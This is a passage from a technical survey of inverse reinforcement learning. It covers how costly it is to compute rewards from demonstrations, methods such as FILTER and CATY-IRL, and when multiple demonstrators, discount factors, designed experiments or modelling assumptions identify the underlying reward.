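$$\max_w \; \sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \ne \pi_D(s)} p\Big( E\big[V^{\pi_D}(s') \mid s, \pi_D(s)\big] - E\big[V^{\pi_D}(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big) \quad \text{subject to } |w_l| \le 1,$$

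where $p$ is the function from the third algorithm that counts losses double. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the problem is still a linear program.

The first algorithm forbade violations of the optimality condition, but this one only penalizes them. Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the chosen features may be unable to express the true reward. Strict constraints might then leave only the zero reward. With a penalty, however, a large margin in one state can offset a violation in another. A reward with a margin of 3 in one sampled state and −1 in another scores $3 - 2 = 1$, which beats the zero reward even though it makes one of the demonstrator's actions wrong.

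Ng and Russell tried the algorithm on the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the car can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The true reward is −1 at each step until the car reaches the flag. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, slides from a later project based on the paper, Ng and Russell divided the positions and velocities into a 120×120 grid to get a model. They built the reward from 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps that depended only on position, and evaluated the objective at 5,000 states.

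This reduced the unknowns from 14,400 to 26, but the comparisons only from 28,800 to 10,000. The assumption that velocity doesn't affect the reward was true here, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the features leave out something important. The experiment also relied on a grid model. A robot arm with six such variables would need $120^6$ cells, or about three trillion, so an observer would have to estimate the values $V_l$ by simulation.

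A reward that satisfies the constraints in the sampled states may still violate them in states the sample leaves out. By a standard theorem on convex problems, a solution with $d$ unknowns that satisfies $N$ randomly drawn constraints violates on average at most a fraction $d/(N+1)$ of all the constraints. With 26 weights and 5,000 strict constraints, that is about 0.5 percent. The theorem limits how many constraints the solution violates, but not how badly. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* therefore also assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly, so that a condition that holds in one state nearly holds in nearby states. This works best when every state is close to a sampled one, which is difficult with many variables. Sampling at intervals of 0.1 takes about 10 points for one variable between 0 and 1, but about a million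 for six such variables.

### Planning inside every update

An observer who has only recordings doesn't know the demonstrator's values in every state, so they can't make the 75 one-step comparisons. Ng and Russell's third algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's method instead compare the demonstrator with a growing list of policies. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, identifies this as constraint generation, a general technique for problems with too many constraints to write down. The technique usually isn't guaranteed to finish quickly, though Abbeel and Ng proved that their method does.

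Each new policy on the list is the best one for the current reward, so the observer has to solve the forward problem every time the reward changes. Maximum entropy methods require similar repeated computation, because each gradient step needs the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and how often that policy visits each state. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes IRL as extremely computationally demanding in large domains for this reason.

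One way to solve the forward problem is to sweep through the states repeatedly, updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In the two-state world with rewards of 0 and 1, the largest error starts at 10 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each sweep, so it takes 66 sweeps to get below 0.01. If the observer changes the reward 200 times and starts from scratch each time, the search takes 13,200 sweeps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single solution takes 917 sweeps. Each sweep also has to cover every state. At a billion states per second, one sweep takes about a second for the building with 30 doors, but about 40 trillion years for one with 100.

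### A tree with a million leaves

A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to find good behaviour by trial and error, which can be much worse. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard methods as a game over episodes of $T$ steps:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_D, f) - J(\pi, f).$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of reward $f$ under policy $\pi$. One player picks the reward under which the demonstrator most outperforms the learner. The other looks for a policy that closes this gap, which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem in every round.

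They prove that in the worst case, this takes on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions with the environment, even if the learner's return may fall short of the demonstrator's by up to half the best possible return. In their example, the agent chooses a branch of a tree at each step and reaches a leaf after $T$ steps. The demonstrator always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. The learner can find out a leaf's reward only by going there, so it may have to visit every leaf. With two branches at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 leaves.

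Imitation is easy in this tree, because someone who watched the demonstrator once and copied its 20 left turns would get the full reward. As Swamy and colleagues interpret it, the theorem shows that the standard methods turn an easy problem into a hard one. The exponential number of attempts again comes from the number of states, which is about two million in this tree. In a 5×5 grid, a learner can explore everything in far fewer than $4^T$ attempts when $T$ is large, because different sequences of actions lead to the same 25 squares.

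### Starting where the demonstrator went

The recordings show which states a good policy passes through, but the standard methods don't use this information when they search for a policy. Swamy and colleagues propose restarting the learner in those states. Their first algorithm works backwards in time. It places the learner where the demonstrator was just before the last step, lets it try different actions, and chooses the policy for that step whose worst shortfall under any candidate reward is smallest. Then it moves one step back and repeats this, with the learner following the policies already chosen for the later steps.

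In the tree, the learner starts one step above the leftmost leaf and tries both branches, then does the same one level higher, and so on. That takes 40 attempts instead of up to a million. In general, each of the $T$ stages needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{|\Pi||F|}{\delta}$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure.

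The formula grows much more slowly than $|A|^T$, but it still gives large numbers. For the tree, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, it gives about 100 million interactions per stage, ignoring the constant factor. This is more than the number of leaves. The formula has an advantage in longer problems. With 60 steps, it gives a total of about 450 billion interactions, while the tree has more than a billion billion leaves.

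Restarting can let errors accumulate. If the average training error per step is $\epsilon$, the learner's total return can fall short of the demonstrator's by as much as $\epsilon T^2$. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner has a 10 percent chance of falling off a cliff at the first one, after which it loses 1 point per step. During training, it starts at the cliff in only one restart out of 100, so the average error is 0.001. In a real episode it always starts there and loses about 10 points on average, which is $0.001 \times 100^2$. Standard IRL trains on whole episodes, so training accounts for the full consequences of the first step, and the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$.

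Behavioural cloning has the same $T^2$ problem and needs no interaction, but it can do worse than a learner that interacts. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows. At each step the agent can move up, move down or stay in its row, and it gets a reward for being in either of the top two. The demonstrator stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step has a 10 percent chance of slipping down a row, and its policies for all later steps keep it in its row. A learner that copies the demonstrator stays in the middle row at the first step and loses 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. A learner that tries out the whole episode finds that it is safer to move up first, since a slip then takes it only to the middle row.

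Their practical method, FILTER, restarts the learner in a demonstrated state with some probability and otherwise begins a normal episode. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, including two versions of a large maze, with 25 demonstrations each. Outside the mazes, they occasionally replaced an agent's action with a random one, because behavioural cloning would otherwise have matched the demonstrator. They compared FILTER with an improved version of generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard method that trains a classifier to tell the learner from the demonstrator. FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions on four of the five tasks. Restarting in demonstrated states half the time worked better than always doing so on the locomotion tasks, where the learner has to get moving before it can match the demonstrator's gait. Always restarting there worked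 best in the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty.

These experiments measured how well the learner performed, not whether the reward resembled the true one. They are therefore good evidence that the method imitates somebody more efficiently, but little evidence of whether it can infer what that person wants. The method also needs an environment that the observer can set to any state. This is usually possible in a simulator, but a real car can't be reset to the middle of a lane change at motorway speed.

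### Doing without the reward

Other ways to avoid repeated planning give up something else, and for some of them it is the reward itself. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* skips the reward and optimises a policy directly. Syed and colleagues had done something similar in 2008 for problems with a known model, by putting the whole search into one linear program. Its unknowns are the entries of the learner's occupancy measure $x(s,a)$:

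$$\max_{x \ge 0,\; t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\phi_l(s) \;\ge\; \hat\mu_{D,l} + t \;\text{ for every feature } l,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s|s',a')\, x(s',a') \;\text{ for every state } s.$$

The second line ensures that some policy could produce these frequencies. The first line requires that policy to beat the demonstrator by at least $t$ on every feature. This makes sense only if more of each feature is better, so the method assumes that no weight is negative.

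In the two-state world, with one feature per state, the demonstrator's feature expectations from A are 1 and 9. Every policy's expectations add up to 10, so none can beat the demonstrator on both features. The program returns $t = 0$ and the demonstrator's own behaviour. A solver also produces a multiplier for each feature constraint, and these multipliers can be read as reward weights. But any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are valid multipliers if B's weight is at least as large as A's, including 0.5 and 0.5. The program removes the inner loop but doesn't fix underspecification or degeneracy. It also needs an unknown for every state and action, so it doesn't help with the 30 doors.

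### Planning only roughly

An observer who does want to infer a reward can save computation by starting each forward problem from the optimal values for the previous reward, since a small change in the reward changes those values only a little. In the two-state world, if no reward changes by more than 0.01, no optimal value changes by more than 0.1, and starting from the old values brings the error below 0.01 in 22 sweeps instead of 66.

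Potential shaping saves the same computation, because using the old values as the potential and starting the sweeps from zero is equivalent to starting from the old values. With a perfect potential, the planner doesn't need to look ahead, because the shaped rewards (−0.9 and 0 in the earlier example) already show the right action in each state. But a perfect potential consists of the optimal values, which the planner is supposed to find. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, though a planner that stops early may choose the wrong one.

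Single-loop methods go further and make only one small improvement to the policy before changing the reward again. With one sweep per update, 200 updates take 200 sweeps instead of 13,200. The gradients are no longer exact, because the policy always lags behind the reward. If each update changes the rewards by at most 0.001, the error in the values settles at 0.09 or less. Updates ten times as large raise this limit to 0.9. The reward must therefore change slowly, which requires more updates and offsets part of the reduction in sweeps.

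For robots with unknown dynamics, *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) also improves the policy gradually, and samples trajectories from it. The maximum entropy model requires $Z$, the sum of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all possible trajectories. The method estimates this sum from the sampled trajectories, weighting each by 1 divided by the probability of drawing it. As the policy gets better at collecting the current reward, it produces more of the trajectories that contribute most to the sum.

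The estimate can be badly wrong if the samples miss those trajectories. Suppose one leaf of the 20-step tree has a reward of 20 and all the others have 0. The true sum is about 486 million, nearly all of it from that one leaf. A thousand random trajectories will almost certainly miss the leaf and give an estimate of about one million. The observer would then greatly overestimate how well this reward explains a demonstrator who goes to the leaf. *Guided Cost Learning* represents the reward by a neural network, which removes the need to design features by hand but also the structure they impose. The method therefore adds two regularisation terms, one of them specifically for episodic tasks.

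### Using the demonstrator's own policy

A soft-optimal demonstrator's recorded choices already contain the solution to the forward problem for the true reward. Economists have used this since Hotz and Miller introduced conditional-choice estimation in 1993. The observer first estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. It then computes, for every action, the feature expectations of taking that action once and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. Finally, it looks for the weights under which these expectations best predict the choices. This last step is an ordinary classification problem with actions as labels, apart from a correction for the entropy of later choices.

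This calculation takes one line for the demonstrator who heads for B 80 percent of the time. Its later choices have the same probabilities from either state, so heading for B instead of A changes only the next reward, which is weighted by 0.9. Therefore $0.9(R(B) - R(A)) = \ln 4$, and the difference is 1.54. The maximum entropy method gives the same answer but requires solving a forward problem at every step.

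This method needs good estimates of the choice frequencies in every state that matters. If the demonstrator passed through a state twice and took the same action both times, the raw frequencies imply infinite odds in favour of that action. In the three-state world, recordings from A and B provide no frequencies for C. A method that solves the forward problem can at least predict behaviour in C from a reward learned from A and B, provided the states share features.

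Another option is to learn $Q$ instead of the reward. The soft-optimal policy follows directly from $Q$ without any planning, so the observer can fit $Q$ to the recorded choices and compute the reward afterwards:

$$r(s,a) = Q_\sigma(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V_\sigma(s').$$

Swamy and colleagues object that $Q$ depends on the transitions and a reward need not. The learner uses data to learn how the environment works, then subtracts that knowledge, which can introduce new errors. They also doubt that the method gives consistent rewards when the recordings come from environments with different transitions. In the two-state world with rewards of 0 and 1, for example, "switch" at A has a value of 9 and "stay" has a value of 8.1. Swapping the two actions swaps these values, so no single $Q$ explains the best behaviour in both worlds, although one reward does. Fitting $Q$ also leaves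 the one free number per state undetermined.

### Scoring one reward at a time

The remedies described so far search for one reward or one policy. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, consider an observer who wants the whole feasible reward set. They assume a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features. Although this structure often makes ordinary reinforcement learning possible with very many states, they prove that the number of answers this observer needs about the demonstrator's behaviour still grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator never randomises and the observer can ask what it would do in any state.

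Suppose a town has a million junctions, and the demonstrator starts at a random one and makes a single turn. Turning left has a reward of $w$ and turning right $-w$, with $w$ between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator turns left everywhere, every $w$ from 0 to 1 fits. If it turns right at just one junction, only $w = 0$ fits. An observer who asks about a thousand junctions has a 0.1 percent chance of finding that junction. The features limit which rewards are possible, but the demonstrator's action at one junction doesn't determine its action at another.

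If the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy, this obstacle disappears, and the amount of exploration needed depends on $d$ instead of the number of states. Real observers rarely know that much. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test for membership in the feasible set with a score:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_D}(r).$$

This score is the amount by which the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under reward $r$, the same loss that Kim and colleagues limit. The feasible set contains the rewards with a score of 0. In the town with one exception, $w = 1$ has a score of 0.000002, because the demonstrator turns the wrong way at only one junction in a million. The feasible set therefore excludes this reward, even though the reward describes the demonstrator almost perfectly.

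In the paper's example, someone slightly prefers a muffin to a cake, hates the soup, and eats the muffin. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A reward function that puts the cake 0.01 above the muffin scores 0.01, and one that gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup scores 2. But a reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup also scores 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. The choice of the muffin gives no information about how the person compares the cake with the soup.

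Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, computes the score in three steps:

1. Explore the environment without any reward in mind, collecting enough data to plan for whatever reward comes later.
2. For a given reward, use these data to estimate the best possible return, and use the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's return.
3. Subtract the second estimate from the first, and accept the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

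In a linear MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, it is enough to have on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \;\text{ recordings} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right) \;\text{ episodes of exploration,}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. All the estimated scores are then within $\epsilon$ of the true ones with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 10 steps, 20 features, an error of 1 on returns between −10 and 10, and 95 percent confidence, the formulas give about 60,000 recordings and 46 million episodes if we ignore constants. These are large numbers, but they are the same for a thousand states and for a billion.

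The saving depends on the linear structure. For an ordinary table of $n$ states and $k$ actions, Lazzati and colleagues prove that scoring every possible reward takes on the order of $\frac{H^3 nk}{\epsilon^2}(n + \log\frac{1}{\delta})$ episodes, and that CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors. This has the same form as Metelli and colleagues' bound for estimating the whole feasible set, so in a table, scoring every reward is no easier than estimating that set. If only a few rewards need scoring, the $n$ in the brackets drops out. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real problems, and they report no experiments.

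The score also depends on the size of the reward. In the two-state world, starting from A, rewards of 1 and 0 have a score of 9, while rewards of 0.1 and 0 have a score of 0.9, although both express the same wrong preference. A threshold of 1 would reject the first pair and accept the second.

CATY-IRL scores candidate rewards but doesn't generate them, so a separate search is needed to find a good one. With linear rewards, the score is a convex function of the weights, because the best return is a maximum of linear functions and the demonstrator's return is linear. An observer could therefore improve the weights step by step, but each step requires finding the best policy for the current weights, which means solving the forward problem again. The exploration data are enough to do this without further interaction. Without additional constraints, however, the search could end at a reward of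 zero, which always has a perfect score.

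## Evidence and assumptions that narrow the set

Many rewards fit the same behaviour equally well, however fast the search is. The remedies so far pick one of them using a penalty, a prior or a convention. An observer can instead narrow the set of rewards that fit, by watching behaviour under other conditions or by making assumptions about the reward.

### Two discount factors

A soft-optimal policy leaves one free number per state, the value $v(s)$. In the two-state world with $\sigma = 1$, three rewards that differ only in $v$ all send the demonstrator to B 71 percent of the time. Suppose the observer can also watch a second demonstrator who has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5:

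| Reward | $v(B) - v(A)$ | Heads for B if $\gamma = 0.9$ | Heads for B if $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being at B (the true reward) | 1 | 71% | 62% |
| Likes the act of heading for B | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Dislikes going to B but badly wants to be there | 10 | 71% | 4% |

The preference for B has an immediate part and a future part, and patience affects only the future part. Let $D$ be $v(B) - v(A)$, which in this world is the same for both demonstrators. The first demonstrator's odds imply a total preference of 0.9. The future part is $0.9D$, so the immediate part is $0.9 - 0.9D$. The second demonstrator has the same immediate part but a future part of $0.5D$, so the total is $0.9 - 0.4D$. This demonstrator chooses B 62 percent of the time, which implies a total of 0.5, so $D = 1$ and the immediate part is 0. The observer can therefore infer, without assuming it, that the demonstrators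 care about the place and not the action.

In general, each demonstrator has its own value function, and both must lead to the same reward. For every state and action,

$$\sigma \log \pi_1(a|s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s'|s,a)\, v_1(s') + v_1(s) \;=\; \sigma \log \pi_2(a|s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s'|s,a)\, v_2(s') + v_2(s).$$

With one demonstrator, any $v$ gives a reward that explains the behaviour. With two, a change in $v_1$ changes the reward, and some change in $v_2$ must produce the same change in the reward through a different discounted expectation. Constant changes can always be matched this way. Cao and colleagues proved that if no other changes can, either the reward is identified up to a constant or no reward explains both demonstrators' behaviour.

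Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in demonstrator $i$'s environment, and let $k$ be the number of actions. Two soft-optimal demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

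$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The equations have $2|S|$ unknowns and must determine everything except one overall level. In the two-state example, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, as required. A third demonstrator adds $|S|$ unknowns but also $|S||A|$ equations, and the required rank becomes $3|S| - 1$.

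The condition seems easy to meet when the environments have no special relationship to each other. Rolland and colleagues found that it held in all 100 of their randomly generated 18-state problems, and on a 100-square grid where only the discount factor differed. Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, starting from six different points. When they used only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the fitted reward reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was wrong in all six runs. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the reward up to a constant.

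A deadline can replace the second demonstrator, because someone with one step left has no future rewards to consider. Suppose the two-state process ends after a fixed number of steps and the reward for ending is the same in both states. A demonstrator who likes being at B heads there 71 percent of the time on the second-to-last step and 50 percent on the last, while one who likes the act of heading for B does so 71 percent of the time on both. Cao and colleagues' general conditions are that the reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know the reward for ending in each state, and the available actions must allow enough variation in how long the agent spends in each state.

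### Two environments

If the two demonstrators are equally patient, different transitions can also help tell rewards apart. Swapping the effects of "stay" and "switch" separates the first two rewards in the table. A demonstrator who likes B still heads there 71 percent of the time, while one who likes certain actions now heads there only 29 percent of the time.

Even a tiny difference between the environments satisfies the rank condition, but the estimate of $D$ may still be very imprecise. Suppose that in the second environment each action has the opposite of its intended effect 1 percent of the time. The total preference for B is then $0.9 - 0.018D$. A demonstrator who likes being at B heads there 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for one who likes the action. An error of half a percentage point in the observer's estimate of this frequency changes the estimate of $D$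 by more than 1. If the two environments instead have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error changes it by only about 0.05.

When transitions are estimated, sampling noise makes two identical environments look slightly different, so the estimated matrix can pass the test when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed $\epsilon \sqrt{2|A|} \max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. This singular value measures how far the equations are from leaving something else undetermined. In the example with the 1 percent failures, the observer would have to know the failure rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

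Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. An exogenous variable, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If a farmer gets 5 extra points on every sunny day, those points never influence a choice, because the farmer gets them regardless of what he or she does. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single exogenous variable prevents full identification of the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in different environments. Not knowing about the farmer's extra points is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather.

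Assuming that the reward depends only on known features can remove this last obstacle. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions, two demonstrators gave a matrix of rank 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, and the same demonstrators' behaviour was enough to identify all three weights exactly. None of these features depends on productivity alone, so the assumption ruled out the part of the reward that behaviour couldn't reveal. The model therefore can't represent owners who value high productivity for its own sake.

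### When nobody knows how patient the demonstrators are

All of this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors, which is a strong assumption. Some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to the next few hours, but hospital records don't include doctors' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies demonstrators who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. It shows that with enough demonstrators to satisfy a similar rank condition, an observer who guesses the factors wrongly will find either that no reward fits or that exactly one does, and that reward may be false.

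Both can happen in the two-state world. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the demonstrators head for B 71 and 62 percent of the time, as before. If the observer guesses discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, no state reward fits both demonstrators, so the observer finds out that something is wrong. If the observer guesses 0.45 and 0.25, a reward difference of 2 fits perfectly, although the true difference is 1.

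Yao and colleagues searched all combinations of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, on three small test problems with three demonstrators each, and found that only the true factors fitted the behaviour. With just two demonstrators on the simplest problem, every pair of factors fitted, each with its own unique reward, and about 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. The researchers conclude that a varied enough group of demonstrators can reveal both the reward and the discount factors.

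That may be true of many problems, but not all. In the two-state world, halving every discount factor and doubling the reward difference changes none of the choices, however many demonstrators there are. Yao and colleagues leave open when the reward is identifiable.

### Experiments that the observer designs

An observer can learn more about the reward by choosing the agent's environments than by waiting for informative ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a strictly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that remains regardless of the experiments.

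They call the second part representational. It covers positive scaling, constant shifts and the all-zero reward. The rest of the ambiguity is experimental. In the three-room world, for example, locking room B would show whether the demonstrator prefers A or C.

If the observer may choose any transitions at all, Amin and Singh's algorithm has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. Each experiment pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent choose, within each pair, where to stay.
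2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Raise or lower $\alpha$ by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent.

Suppose the true rewards of rooms A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.9. The agent prefers C to a gamble between A and B when the chance of B is 50, 75 or 87.5 percent, but takes the gamble when the chance is 93.75 percent. These four experiments place C's reward between 0.875 and 0.9375. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as $\log(|S|/\epsilon)$. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

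Few experimenters can send a subject to any state with any probability. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze, for example, but can't make one step carry the mouse from corner to corner. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the one that eliminates the largest volume of possible rewards in the worst case. They prove that this greedy rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

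They tried this on 10×10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. They began by fitting rewards to single mazes with Ng and Russell's first algorithm, using 100 mazes and ten values of $\lambda$. Even the best combination of maze and $\lambda$ was wrong by more than 5 points, on average, in its worst square. The agent's behaviour in a single maze doesn't show how much it values a small reward if it never has a reason to choose that reward over the large one. If new walls put the large reward eleven steps away and a small one four steps away, the agent's choice shows how their values compare.

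### Tasks that arrive one after another

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the person's reward into a known part that is specific to each task and an unknown part that is the same in every task. When the person parks a car, the known part might reward ending up in the space, and the unknown part might include a penalty for boxing in the neighbours.

The known part provides a scale for measuring a person's own rewards, so only a constant remains undetermined. In the two-state world, if the task adds 2 points for each step at A, a person whose own rewards are 0 at A and 1 at B stays at A, while a person with 0 and 5 goes to B. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can vary the added points by binary search for all states at once. About seven demonstrations then determine every reward to within 0.01 if the rewards lie between −1 and 1, whether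 there are ten states or a million.

This relies on the person valuing the payments as much as the learner assumes. If they care only half as much about the task, their intrinsic preferences will seem twice as strong as they are.

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In the second setting, even an adversary may choose them. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if it falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of surprises is at most

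$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters, each between −1 and 1. The bound measures returns per step, as discounted averages. With 10 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows at most 1,064 surprises, even over a billion tasks.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward it hasn't ruled out and acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. A surprise occurs when the demonstration beats the learner's policy under the true reward but not under the central one. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, whose volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times that of the previous one. The learner never discards rewards within $\epsilon/2$ of the true one, so the volume has a lower bound and the surprises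 must eventually stop.

The person must act optimally in every task and notice every serious mistake the learner makes, and the learner must know the transitions and the task's reward. The learner also needs the discounted frequency with which the person's policy visits each state, which a single recording doesn't provide. If the person instead shows one run from the state where the learner went wrong, the learner has to collect a batch of mistakes before each update, and the bound grows by a factor of about $1/\epsilon^2$. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ serious mistakes.

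A learner can rarely surprise the person and still not have found the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the person again. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the learner's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one once no possible task could lead it to surprise the person, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't guarantee that no such task remains.

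### Fixing the reward of one action

Without a second environment, the observer has to make an assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one action at zero in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to Magnac and Thesmar. It works because it supplies exactly the one missing number per state. Setting $r(s, a_0) = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula gives

$$v(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_0)\, v(s') - \sigma \log \pi(a_0|s),$$

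which is one linear equation for each state. These equations always have a unique solution, and once $v$ is fixed, so are all the other rewards.

An assumption can produce a unique reward function that is still wrong. Suppose an observer of the two-state world assumes that staying earns nothing. The formula then gives a reward of 9 for switching at A and −9 for switching at B. This reproduces the 71 percent exactly, but it treats all of B's attraction as a reward for leaving A. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, an agent with this reward chooses "switch" at A, remains there and collects 9 points at every step.

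The assumption failed because staying is worth more at B than at A. If staying had been worth 3 in both states, the assumption would have been harmless, because it would only have shifted every reward by 3. So the anchor's reward needs to be the same in every state. That can be reasonable for a shopper who leaves without buying anything, but it is less reasonable for a car owner who keeps the old car, because a two-year-old car is more pleasant to keep than a twenty-year-old one.

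### Rewards that depend only on the state

A state-only reward can't explain every policy, so an observer who assumes the reward depends only on the state can sometimes discover that the assumption is false. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward explaining the policy exists exactly when a system of $|S||A|$ equations in $|S|$ unknowns has a solution. If it has none, they suggest finding the values that come closest to solving it, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

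Even a true assumption may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose someone spends each morning at home or in a café and each evening at home or in a cinema. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to every morning reward and subtracting 1 from every evening reward changes no decision, because mornings and evenings alternate whatever the person does. An observer can therefore learn whether this person prefers the cinema to an evening at home, but not whether they prefer evenings to mornings. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either. When transitions are deterministic, choices identify the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

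A false assumption can also pass the test, for example when the demonstrator likes the act of heading for B. An observer would discover the error by also watching a second demonstrator with a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues found that an observer with two such demonstrators can identify an arbitrary reward under exactly the same condition on the transitions that lets an observer with one demonstrator identify a state-only reward. When that condition holds, an observer with a second demonstrator doesn't need to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

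### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change during an episode. For example, an animal might explore, then look for water when it gets thirsty, then go home. A reward that can change at every step could explain any behaviour, so they look for the simplest explanation, using one of two definitions of simplicity.

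The first is the smallest number of changes in the reward. Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds the minimum in polynomial time. The second is the lowest rank. If the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of a few unknown features, the matrix with these rewards as its columns has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

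They tested the first method on a 5×5 grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward. It found all five changes when given the exact policy. When given recorded episodes instead, it found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 episodes, 3.5 with one million, and all five only with eight million. It never reported too many changes, so with limited data it makes the demonstrator's reward look more constant than it is. In the second method's test, the weights the demonstrator placed on a home square and a water square drifted over time. The method recovered both features when given the exact policy, and its rewards predicted behaviour in two altered grids better than a baseline with a single constant reward.

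The simplest explanation can be wrong even with perfect data. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world acts twice. It doesn't care where it is at the first step but wants to be at B at the second. It heads for B 71 percent of the time on its first move and chooses at random on its last. A constant reward of 1 at B and 0 at the other state also explains this behaviour, so the method infers that the demonstrator wanted to be at B all along. The method does worse when the preference drifts a little at every step, because it has to represent the drift as a few sudden jumps or as no change.

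### Do people have one reward to find?

To combine evidence from several environments, the observer must assume that the same reward guided behaviour in all of them, which may be false. Someone who drives patiently on holiday may drive aggressively to work, and two doctors who treat the same patient differently may disagree about the risks rather than discount the future differently. The assumption is especially doubtful for evidence from two discount factors, since it normally comes from two different people.

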